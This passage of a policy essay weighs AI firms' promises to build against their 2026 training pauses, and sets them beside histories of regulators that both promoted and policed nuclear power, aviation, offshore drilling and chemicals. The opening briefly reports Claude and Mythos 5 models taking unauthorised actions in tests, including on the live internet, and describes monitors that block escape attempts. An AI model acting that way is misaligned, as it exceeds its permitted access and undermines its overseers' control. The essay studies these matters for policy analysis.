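By the start of September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused or slowed some training and releases. Anthropic did so after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The tests required the models to run without their normal cyber safeguards. In one case, an outside firm's misconfigured test environment gave a model internet access. Britain's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's tests.

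Both companies also changed how they monitor their models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and pause the activity automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and then calls in a human. It had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

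These pauses delayed the work promised in item 8, and neither company seems to have treated the promise as a reason not to pause. But the pauses don't show that the companies put safety ahead of profit. A developer whose models break into other people's systems can lose customers, face lawsuits and provoke regulators, so a purely commercial company might have paused too. Commercial motives can speed up a launch in June and stop a training run in August, depending on whether waiting or going ahead looks more expensive at the time.

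Journalists also reported in September that OpenAI executives had set aside internal security warnings. If so, this fits the worry about pressure, which is that senior people will go ahead despite dangers their staff have identified. But it would only count against OpenAI's promise to build if the executives had cited that promise or the benefits of a prompt release. Otherwise, a launch date or a rival's progress would explain the decision just as well.

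### Six weeks in November

The most important counterevidence came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, or longer if the company's progress on safety and security was still unsatisfactory by then, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

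Anthropic delayed training its latest model for time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Unlike the pauses of late summer, this delay did not follow an accident. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Views differ on how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up half of a three-month lead. Yet investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record share sale less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought that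 a safer model would sell better, or that the delay would hardly matter.

StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and commenters argued about whether the pause was real restraint. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway, in which case it would be giving up little. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly.

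A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that the company was also moving staff to safety work. Over recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and Nolan reported that it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, including several senior leaders. This is better evidence of sacrifice than the delay, because a company can pause when it is convenient, but engineers who move to safety work can't keep building models. It also resembles the promise that Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have made in February, to keep a minimum number of safety staff, though moving staff is a weaker step than promising to keep them there.

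The pause may not be long or costly enough to change Mowshowitz's mind about the company, though an extension in January would strengthen the case.

Anthropic's written policy probably did not force the delay. In August the company had judged that its models did not yet double the rate of AI progress, according to the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*. By November it had declared the research threshold met on the basis of expected progress, so some of its promises to delay could apply. But those promises depend on a significant lead over rivals or on strong evidence that every close rival is careful. Amodei described companies as a few months apart, which suggests he did not think Anthropic had such a lead. He also wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard, which sounds like a new choice rather than an old obligation.

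He did cite AI's "great benefits", but as a reason to reject a complete halt to development. His other reasons were that authoritarian states might build AI first and that he believes developers can build it safely. Citing benefits this way still allows a six-week delay. That is reasonable, since few patients will lose much if one company trains its next model in January instead of November.

### Fourteen days alone, 90 days together

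Amodei made the announcement in an essay about how governments should regulate AI. He also proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, and this proposal shows more about what holds Anthropic back than the delay does. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help create the next one. On its own, Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

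Amodei is therefore prepared to wait roughly four to six times as long if his rivals have to wait too. This preference makes sense if the main drawback of waiting alone is falling behind. If he were mainly concerned about the benefits people lose through delay, we would expect the opposite preference, because a 90-day wait for every company would postpone those benefits much more than a 14-day wait for one. The shorter period is an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it, but for now the difference is some of the clearest evidence that competition limits the company's restraint more than its hopes for AI do.

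He also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. In February, Anthropic dropped a very similar promise to pause, partly because it thought unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead, Semafor reported. The company now seems to want such a rule only if it binds everyone.

The essay was the sequel to September's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed a three-step plan. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would then jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has begun working with evaluators. The other two steps depend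 on governments.

### Does leading the field make it safer?

Anthropic's case for building frontier models depends on what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains one way it works. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

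The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. Eleven companies also published safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, as his theory predicts. But the Seoul pledge and new laws also pushed companies to publish them, and the account of recruitment comes from a chief executive describing his own company's good influence. Companies can also follow each other in weakening their promises. When a well-known developer drops a promise to pause, its rivals will find it easier to justify never having made one.

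Amodei thinks that a leading company can pull others upward "with more force", but he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", a problem that many of Anthropic's defenders do not address. He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, though he believes its record supports the strategy overall. In a footnote he adds that a company can have some influence without leading. That weakens the case for being first, since a company in third place could spread good practices while doing less to speed up everyone else.

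Critics think the acceleration has been worse than he says. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke there. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023, issued a statement in November on the race to self-improving AI.

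Dearnaley's defence of Anthropic helps show what the two sides would have to measure. He imagines that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic wins the race to build it, but only a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. If staying in the race gives Anthropic a 40% chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 60% to 68%.

But that calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't speed up the race. If it does, and this lowers everyone's chances by ten percentage points because safety researchers have less time, the overall chance falls to 58%, and the world would be better off if Anthropic had stayed out. The break-even point is a drop of eight percentage points. Nobody has measured the advantage of having Anthropic win or the harm from the added speed, so both sides rely heavily on judgement.

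The company's staff are also badly placed to judge the 20-point advantage. People tend to think their own team is more careful than its rivals, and employees of every leading developer could make the same argument. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, this belief would count as enmity, which leads teams to give up safety to win. A promise to be the company that brings AI's benefits safely could therefore add to the pressure even if everyone who makes it is sincere.

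The November delay is a small test of Amodei's theory. If other companies move engineers to safety work or adopt waiting periods, he will have some evidence that Anthropic can slow the race while leading it. If they use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will find it harder to justify the next delay to its new shareholders.

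## Agencies that promoted and policed the same technology

An AI company with a safety framework has to sell its models and decide whether they are too dangerous to sell. Some public agencies have had a similar dual mandate, and their records are much longer and more open than any AI company's. The table lists the duties of five of them.

| Body | Duty to promote | Duty to protect | What became of the pairing |
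|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), under a 1954 law | "encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" | Protect public health and safety | Congress split the agency in 1974 |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under a 1958 law | "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" | Regulate air commerce for safety | Congress removed part of the duty to promote in 1996 |
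| US Minerals Management Service, from 1982 | Lease the seabed for "expeditious and orderly development" and collect the revenue | Enforce safety and environmental rules offshore | The government broke it up in 2010 and 2011 |
| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, from 2001 | None of its own, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Ensure nuclear safety | An independent regulator replaced it in 2012 |
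| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), from 1957 | "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" | Check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons | Still in force |

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The AEC was already making America's nuclear weapons when Congress gave it the two duties in the table. Walker (2000) writes in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, an official history, that the hurry to build power plants came mostly from fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Nobody expected an immediate shortage of electricity. One commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race".

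The two duties soon came into conflict. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had meanwhile told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

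The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before it operated the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on this basis. He had the power to wait for the answers, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". AI companies' public records contain few statements this direct. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, though the accident harmed nobody outside the plant.

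The staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC recommended against separating regulation from promotion, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the advisers' reports public and required hearings on every reactor. The AEC opposed these reforms but accepted them because they were attached to an accident insurance scheme it wanted.

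A more serious conflict arose over emergency cooling. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors several times larger than any in operation. Experts realised that if a large reactor lost its cooling water and its fuel melted, the fuel might break out of the containment building. Safety therefore depended on a backup system that would flood the reactor with water, and engineers had very little evidence that it would work. The AEC was building a test reactor to find out, but it diverted money from that project to developing breeder reactors.

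In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a small model of a reactor. About 90% of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result was worrying but not conclusive. According to a later history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from its overseers in Congress. At the time, utilities wanted faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme.

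The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called them "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. After hearings that ran from January 1972 to July 1973, the AEC lowered the maximum temperature it allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Larger tests later in the decade suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the rules assumed. The AEC's optimism may therefore have been justified, but in 1971 the agency had no good way of knowing that, and it hid the contrary evidence.

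Walker thinks the AEC considered growth a more immediate concern than safety, though not a more important one. Officials could easily believe that scientists would solve the remaining safety problems in time, but they couldn't assume that companies would build reactors. An agency can sincerely rank safety first and still spend this year's money and attention on something else, which is a subtler fault than recklessness and probably a more common one.

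### What the split of 1974 changed

Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974, partly because of the conflict of interest. The NRC took over regulation and a new energy research agency took over development, and both began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) shows that the bill's other main purpose was to bring scattered energy research together during an energy crisis.

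The committee called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished", but regulation's share of the combined budget for civilian reactor development and regulation had already risen from 3.8% in 1969 to 14% by 1974, before the split. The new regulator was to have 1,923 staff instead of 1,400. The reorganisation accounted for only 178 of the 523 extra posts, because the AEC's own budget request would have raised the number to 1,745.

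The regulators' operating budget was also to rise, from $54.4 million to $125.4 million, but $53 million of the new total was for safety research that the AEC's development side had previously managed. The committee estimated the net cost of the whole reorganisation at about $4 million a year. Most of the growth in regulation thus came from the industry's growth and the transfer of existing work. If reactors became safer after 1975, it would be hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the dual mandate.

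The separation left the NRC with no duty to promote nuclear power, but the agency still made the kind of decision that critics had blamed on that duty. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In 2001, more than 25 years after the separation, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to look for cracks, then let it run until February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

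### The Federal Aviation Administration

On 11 May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators without safety caps, and at least one of them went off. In 1988, after an in-flight fire on another airliner, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended that the FAA require fire detectors and extinguishers in such holds. The board concluded in its *ValuJet592 Accident Report* that flight 592 would probably not have crashed if the FAA had required them.

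The FAA had dropped the idea in 1993 because it wrongly judged that the equipment would cost more than it was worth, which was in effect a net-benefit test. Its duty to promote aviation may have made it more sympathetic to airlines' costs. But an agency without that duty could have made the same calculation, since American regulators commonly weigh the costs of their rules.

The FAA's oversight of ValuJet is also open to more than one explanation, but it looks more like bad administration than a decision to favour the industry. The airline grew from two aircraft in late 1993 to about 50, and the manager of the local FAA office asked for more inspectors. His superiors refused because his office had enough under a staffing formula that took no account of how fast an airline was growing. The NTSB found that the shortage of inspectors and the FAA's weak oversight of maintenance contributed to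 the accident.

The FAA had begun to restrain ValuJet before the crash. It started a special review in February 1996, and on 29 February it told the airline to get approval before expanding any further, as Lopez reported in Flight International. Neither the FAA nor the airline told the public. Three days after the crash, the FAA's head, David Hinson, told senators that when his agency called an airline safe, "it is safe to fly. There is no grey area", according to FlightGlobal. The next day he ordered a 30-day investigation of ValuJet. The promotional duty explains this reassurance better than it explains the missing inspectors, because an agency responsible for the industry's growth has a reason to keep its doubts private even while it acts on them.

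In June the transport secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to give the FAA a single mission of "safety and only safety". A senator who had drafted some of the reforms said they would settle the question "once and for all", according to the Congressional Record. *Public Law 104–264* (1996), enacted in October, made a narrower change. Its section entitled "Elimination of dual mandate" deleted "promoting" from the FAA's mandate but kept "encouraging". In December 2025 the U.S. Code still required the head of the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

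Congress made a more useful change in the same section by naming safety and security as "the highest priorities in air commerce". An agency can pursue two aims if it knows which one takes priority when they conflict. Most of the AI pledges don't include a statement like this.

The FAA finally required the cargo-hold equipment in 1998, and deaths on American airliners fell sharply over the following decade. But several other changes might each have saved more lives than removing the word "promoting". The 1996 law authorised about $19 billion over two years for the FAA's work, including more aircraft inspections, according to the Congressional Record. The conference report on the law noted that an FAA review after the recent accidents had found that the agency needed more staff. Congress also protected safety information that airlines volunteered, which made them more willing to report near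 misses.

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and are evidence against relying on such wording. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that a faulty flight-control system could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It had also let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification on its behalf.

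### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and policed their safety. In 2008 it brought in about $23 billion, which made it one of the US government's largest sources of revenue after taxes. Its safety work raised almost no money and could slow the drilling that produced so much revenue.

The clearest conflict was over a rule the agency proposed in 1991, which would have required each company to have a written system for managing safety, including training, hazard analysis and changes of equipment. Oil companies objected and offered to follow a voluntary standard of their own, which the agency accepted. The agency returned to the subject several times, and in 2009 it proposed a weaker version that covered only some parts of such a system. It still had no such rule in force on 20 April 2010, when the Deepwater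 Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history.

The agency had also approved BP's plan for the well a year earlier without a detailed environmental review, partly because Congress had given it only 30 days to decide on such plans. A review might not have prevented the blowout, whose immediate causes included bad cement and a misread pressure test, but it might have led BP to prepare better for a spill.

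A national commission appointed by President Obama concluded that the agency had a built-in incentive to promote drilling. It also blamed a lack of money, training and engineering expertise, which would have weakened even a regulator responsible only for safety. The commission found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had moved offshore safety out of its energy department after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Norway had created a separate safety authority in 2004. But both countries also required companies to demonstrate that their operations were safe, while the American agency mostly checked compliance with detailed rules, so the comparison can't separate the effect of independence from the effect of better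 rules.

The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency's breakup in May 2010. By October 2011 three bodies had taken over its work, one each for leasing, revenue and safety. The long-delayed rule on safety management arrived in October 2010, before the new safety bureau existed, so the disaster probably did more than the reorganisation to bring it about. In 2016 Congress's auditors found that the new bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement. In 2019 the bureau relaxed some of the rules on preventing blowouts to reduce the burden on companies, as the president had asked. It didn't sell leases or collect royalties, but it still worked for a government that wanted more drilling.

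### Japan before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had a purely protective purpose in law, but it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was responsible for energy supply and promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry during their careers.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, called the accident "manmade". It found that by 2006 both the safety agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, knew a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power. The agency knew TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the danger but did not order it to act. The agency also failed to pass on American measures for coping with a loss of power, which the commission thought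 might have prevented the accident.

The commission attributed this mainly to collusion. Regulators and TEPCO both feared that tougher standards would cast doubt on reactors already running, encourage lawsuits and lead to shutdowns. TEPCO also knew far more about its plants than the regulators did, so they depended on it. Moving the agency to another ministry would have weakened its ties to the promoters of nuclear power but would not have given the regulators TEPCO's knowledge.

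A new Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the industry ministry, took over in September 2012 and set much stricter standards the next year. From September 2013 to August 2015, no Japanese reactor was running. In 2024 the authority formally rejected a restart for the first time, at a reactor that may stand above an active fault. This is the sharpest change in conduct in any of the five cases, but it followed one of the worst nuclear accidents in history, and local governments and courts also kept reactors closed. The shutdowns had drawbacks too, because Japan replaced much of the lost electricity by burning imported coal and gas, which pollute the air.

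### The IAEA, which kept both duties

The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology and also runs inspections, called safeguards, to check that they are not making weapons. It publishes safety standards but can't license or close a reactor. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty the IAEA administers, requires each member country to separate its nuclear regulator from anyone promoting nuclear power, but the IAEA has never applied this principle to itself.

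The IAEA has a practical reason to promote nuclear technology as well as police it. Many countries would see little point in accepting inspectors if they got nothing in return, so help with medicine, farming and energy is part of what persuades them. If the agency stopped promoting the technology, it might have a more focused mission but fewer places to inspect.

The two duties clashed in November 2006, when Iran asked for technical help to make a heavy-water reactor at Arak safer. The reactor could have produced plutonium for weapons, so the IAEA's governing board left the project out of its aid programme. The next year the agency suspended all or part of 22 of its 55 aid projects in Iran to comply with United Nations sanctions. Concern about weapons prevailed both times, although the pressure came more from member governments and the Security Council than from the IAEA's statute.

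The IAEA's worst failure was in Iraq, which hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the work took place at a site the inspectors visited regularly. The main weakness was that inspectors checked the material a country had declared and had little power to look for anything else. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a new agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice in countries that accept it. A body can therefore police a technology more strictly while still promoting it, if its members agree to give it more power.

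### Putting benefits back

In the United States, opinion has recently shifted the other way. In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate had passed 88 to 2. The act required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a new statement, under which it protects the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

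President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, health and the environment. The order also sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and cuts the independent advisory committee on reactor safety, which objected to the breeder reactor in 1956, to the legal minimum. During a later lapse in government funding, the NRC stopped normal operations but, according to a notice on its website, continued critical health and safety functions and "essential progress" on tasks that included those in the order.

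The argument for these changes is that the NRC had kept people from using a comparatively safe source of energy. By widely used estimates that include Chernobyl and Fukushima, coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution. An official whose only duty is reactor safety gets the blame for an accident but not for deaths from a coal plant that a reactor could have replaced. If that official delays a good reactor by five years, the regulator will record no harm from the delay. This is the best historical argument for counting benefits, and it doesn't depend on trusting the industry.

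The NRC's share of the blame is less clear. Between 2012 and 2018 it approved licences for 14 large reactors. Only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have gone into operation, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Utilities never started most of the others, largely because gas was cheap and reactors were expensive, so a shortage of permits doesn't explain why they weren't built. But the NRC's rules do raise the cost of building a reactor, and it charges applicants by the hour for its reviews, so it could have discouraged projects that never reached the application stage.

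The law and the order also differ on safety. The word "unnecessarily" in the ADVANCE Act allows the NRC to impose any delay that makes reactors safer, so the act mostly targets waste. The order's wording is closer to a net-benefit test, because it lets an economic gain count against a safety concern. Existing law limits this. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what counts as "adequate protection" of the public, though it may do so when deciding on protection beyond that level. The NRC can therefore weigh benefits only for reactors that already meet an absolute limit. A commission under pressure to approve reactors could still lower its standard for adequate protection. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners.

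Any increase in accidents from these changes would take years to appear, and so would most of the benefits, because reactors take so long to build.

### How far the history can be trusted

People have mostly studied agencies that had accidents. Suppose 100 agencies have dual mandates, another 100 have only a duty of safety, and ten in each group suffer a disaster. The dual mandate would have made no difference. But an investigator who looked into the ten disasters at agencies with dual mandates would find officials who wanted the technology to grow, and could easily blame the mandate. Nobody has assembled the full list of agencies needed to rule out this mistake.

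Changes after an accident are also hard to interpret. A disaster frightens companies, attracts money and makes politicians willing to accept delay, whatever happens to the agency's legal duties. Accidents this severe are so rare that several years without one after a reform prove little. An agency with a 2% chance of a disaster each year would have an 82% chance of going ten years without one even if the reform did nothing.

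The evidence from documents is better than the evidence from accidents because it doesn't depend on a later disaster. Vance's explanation of his vote and the AEC's concealment of the cooling tests show officials letting an industry's growth affect safety decisions, which makes it likely that a duty to promote can do harm. Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX make it just as likely that regulators will still be tempted after the duty is removed, since they can worry about companies' costs without any legal instruction to do so.

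### Where AI companies resemble these agencies

Like the AEC in the 1950s, AI companies are in a race, have few qualified people outside the organisations doing the work, and face problems where safety is largely a matter of judgement. Some also expect to solve later the problems they can't solve now. Capability, which they can measure, will tend to seem more immediate to them than safety, as new reactors did to the AEC.

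The AEC's caution also depended on what rules nuclear power's competitors faced. In the late 1960s, critics wanted the AEC to limit the warm water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers, which could harm fish. The AEC replied that it had no legal power to do so, and the courts agreed. It then opposed bills granting it that power unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared putting nuclear power at a disadvantage. Similarly, Amodei is willing to accept a much longer wait between models if his rivals must wait too. The dispute over warm water faded after Congress passed a law that also covered most fossil fuel plants. According to Walker's colleagues at the NRC, an even more important reason was that utilities found that lawsuits, delays and a bad reputation cost them more than cooling towers.

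The comparison is weakest on who approves the product. Officials at the AEC and the FAA did not profit from approving a product, whereas an AI company keeps the revenue from the models it approves. The nearest equivalent in these cases is Boeing's employees certifying Boeing's aircraft, but even they worked under the FAA, which could ground the fleet, and today's AI safety institutes have no such power.

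The reform of 1996 would therefore do little for an AI company. Removing the promise to "develop and deploy" from a safety framework would not change the company's investors, customers or rivals. The split of 1974 is a better model, but for AI it would mean giving the decision to an outside body, and Congress would have to create most of that body from scratch. In 1974 Congress could move an existing staff of 1,400 regulators to a new agency, whereas most of the people who understand frontier models well enough to regulate them work for the companies that make them.

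AI development also moves faster than reactor construction. The AEC could approve construction of the breeder reactor in 1956 with safety questions unanswered because the company would need years to build it and a second licence to run it. OpenAI released Astra within a month of its first warning about the model. A regulator that took 18 months to review an AI model, the deadline that critics of the NRC consider fast, would still be reviewing it after the developer had replaced it.

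## Measured effects of safety codes, deadlines and talk of benefits

The history of nuclear and aviation regulators is hard to interpret because nobody can see what the same agency would have done without its duty to promote the industry. Researchers in other fields have had better comparisons. Some chemical companies adopted a voluntary safety code and others did not, American drug reviewers worked for years without deadlines before getting them, and psychologists have told some people but not others about a technology's benefits. Little of this research is about AI, but it tests several ways a promise to build could weaken a safety rule.

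### Chemical plants inside and outside a safety code

In 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

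Like AI developers that write safety frameworks, the member companies set their own targets. A member had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose how much and by what means, and could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

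One of the ten principles is close to a capability commitment. Members promise to "develop and produce chemicals", but only ones that people can make, transport, use and dispose of safely. Item 8 of the White House pledge has no such condition.

In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

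The firms that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The gap was modest, at about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. Compared with the years before the code began, firms outside the association sped up their yearly reductions by roughly 11 percentage points from 1990, while members sped up by less than two. Total releases fell by nearly half over the whole period, but apparently not because of the code. Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

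King and Lenox suggest that once careful and careless companies had all signed the same principles, the public could no longer easily tell them apart, so the careless ones had less reason to improve. But they are cautious about claiming that the code did harm. When they compared each firm only with its own record, members' slower progress relative to their peers was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left in those years. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

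Selection is also a problem. Some firms may have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted advice, so they could have lagged behind even if the code helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local rules force a company to clean up its New Jersey plant, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, including its Louisiana plant, where those rules do not apply. Comparing Louisiana plants whose owners did and did not have such a reason to join helps separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of firm that wants it.

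Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, the two economists estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of that decline.

This estimate is reliable only if cleaner methods do not spread between a company's plants, for example from engineers in New Jersey to their colleagues in Louisiana. The size of the effect also varies with the method of analysis. An earlier draft by the same economists, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a rise of 7% to 9% in a related measure, air pollution relative to a plant's size, and only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that the code did not speed up members' pollution cuts is stronger than the evidence that it made members dirtier.

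Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. Depending on the statistical method, estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, with the larger figure representing a 69% fall. A plausible reason is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary AI code should work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as a model deleting customers' files, and worst against dangers that mostly threaten outsiders.

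### What outside certification added

King and Lenox hoped that independent checks would let the code fulfil its promise. The industry told The Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification.

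*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, and accidents are rare enough that even a useful reform might not show up clearly.

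A likely explanation is that certifiers checked whether a company had a management system and followed it, rather than whether it polluted less. AI developers could repeat this mistake. For example, the outside reviewers who check Anthropic's procedures each year could find nothing wrong even if the company accepted more risk every year.

The trade association still presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that since 2017 members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% and greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output by 14%. It gives no figures for companies outside the programme, so readers cannot tell whether membership made any difference. The audit of the White House AI pledge has the same limitation, because it scored only companies that had signed.

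A voluntary code can work if members face sanctions for breaking it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American utilities inspect one another's reactors. The institute has twice given its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute also has fewer members than the chemical association, and regulation limited competition among them. Leading AI developers are also few, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies, and in most countries no regulator could order the equivalent of a shutdown.

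These studies are good evidence about voluntary codes without penalties but provide little evidence about promises to build, because every member accepted the same ten principles and nobody could compare a version that mentioned producing chemicals with one that did not. The industry now pairs safety and production more openly. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* describes the programme's goal as promoting safety along with innovation and production, and quotes the association's head on helping to solve "the world's biggest challenges", which is very close to item 8. But that language is much more recent than the pollution King and Lenox measured, so it cannot explain their results.

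### Drugs approved just before a deadline

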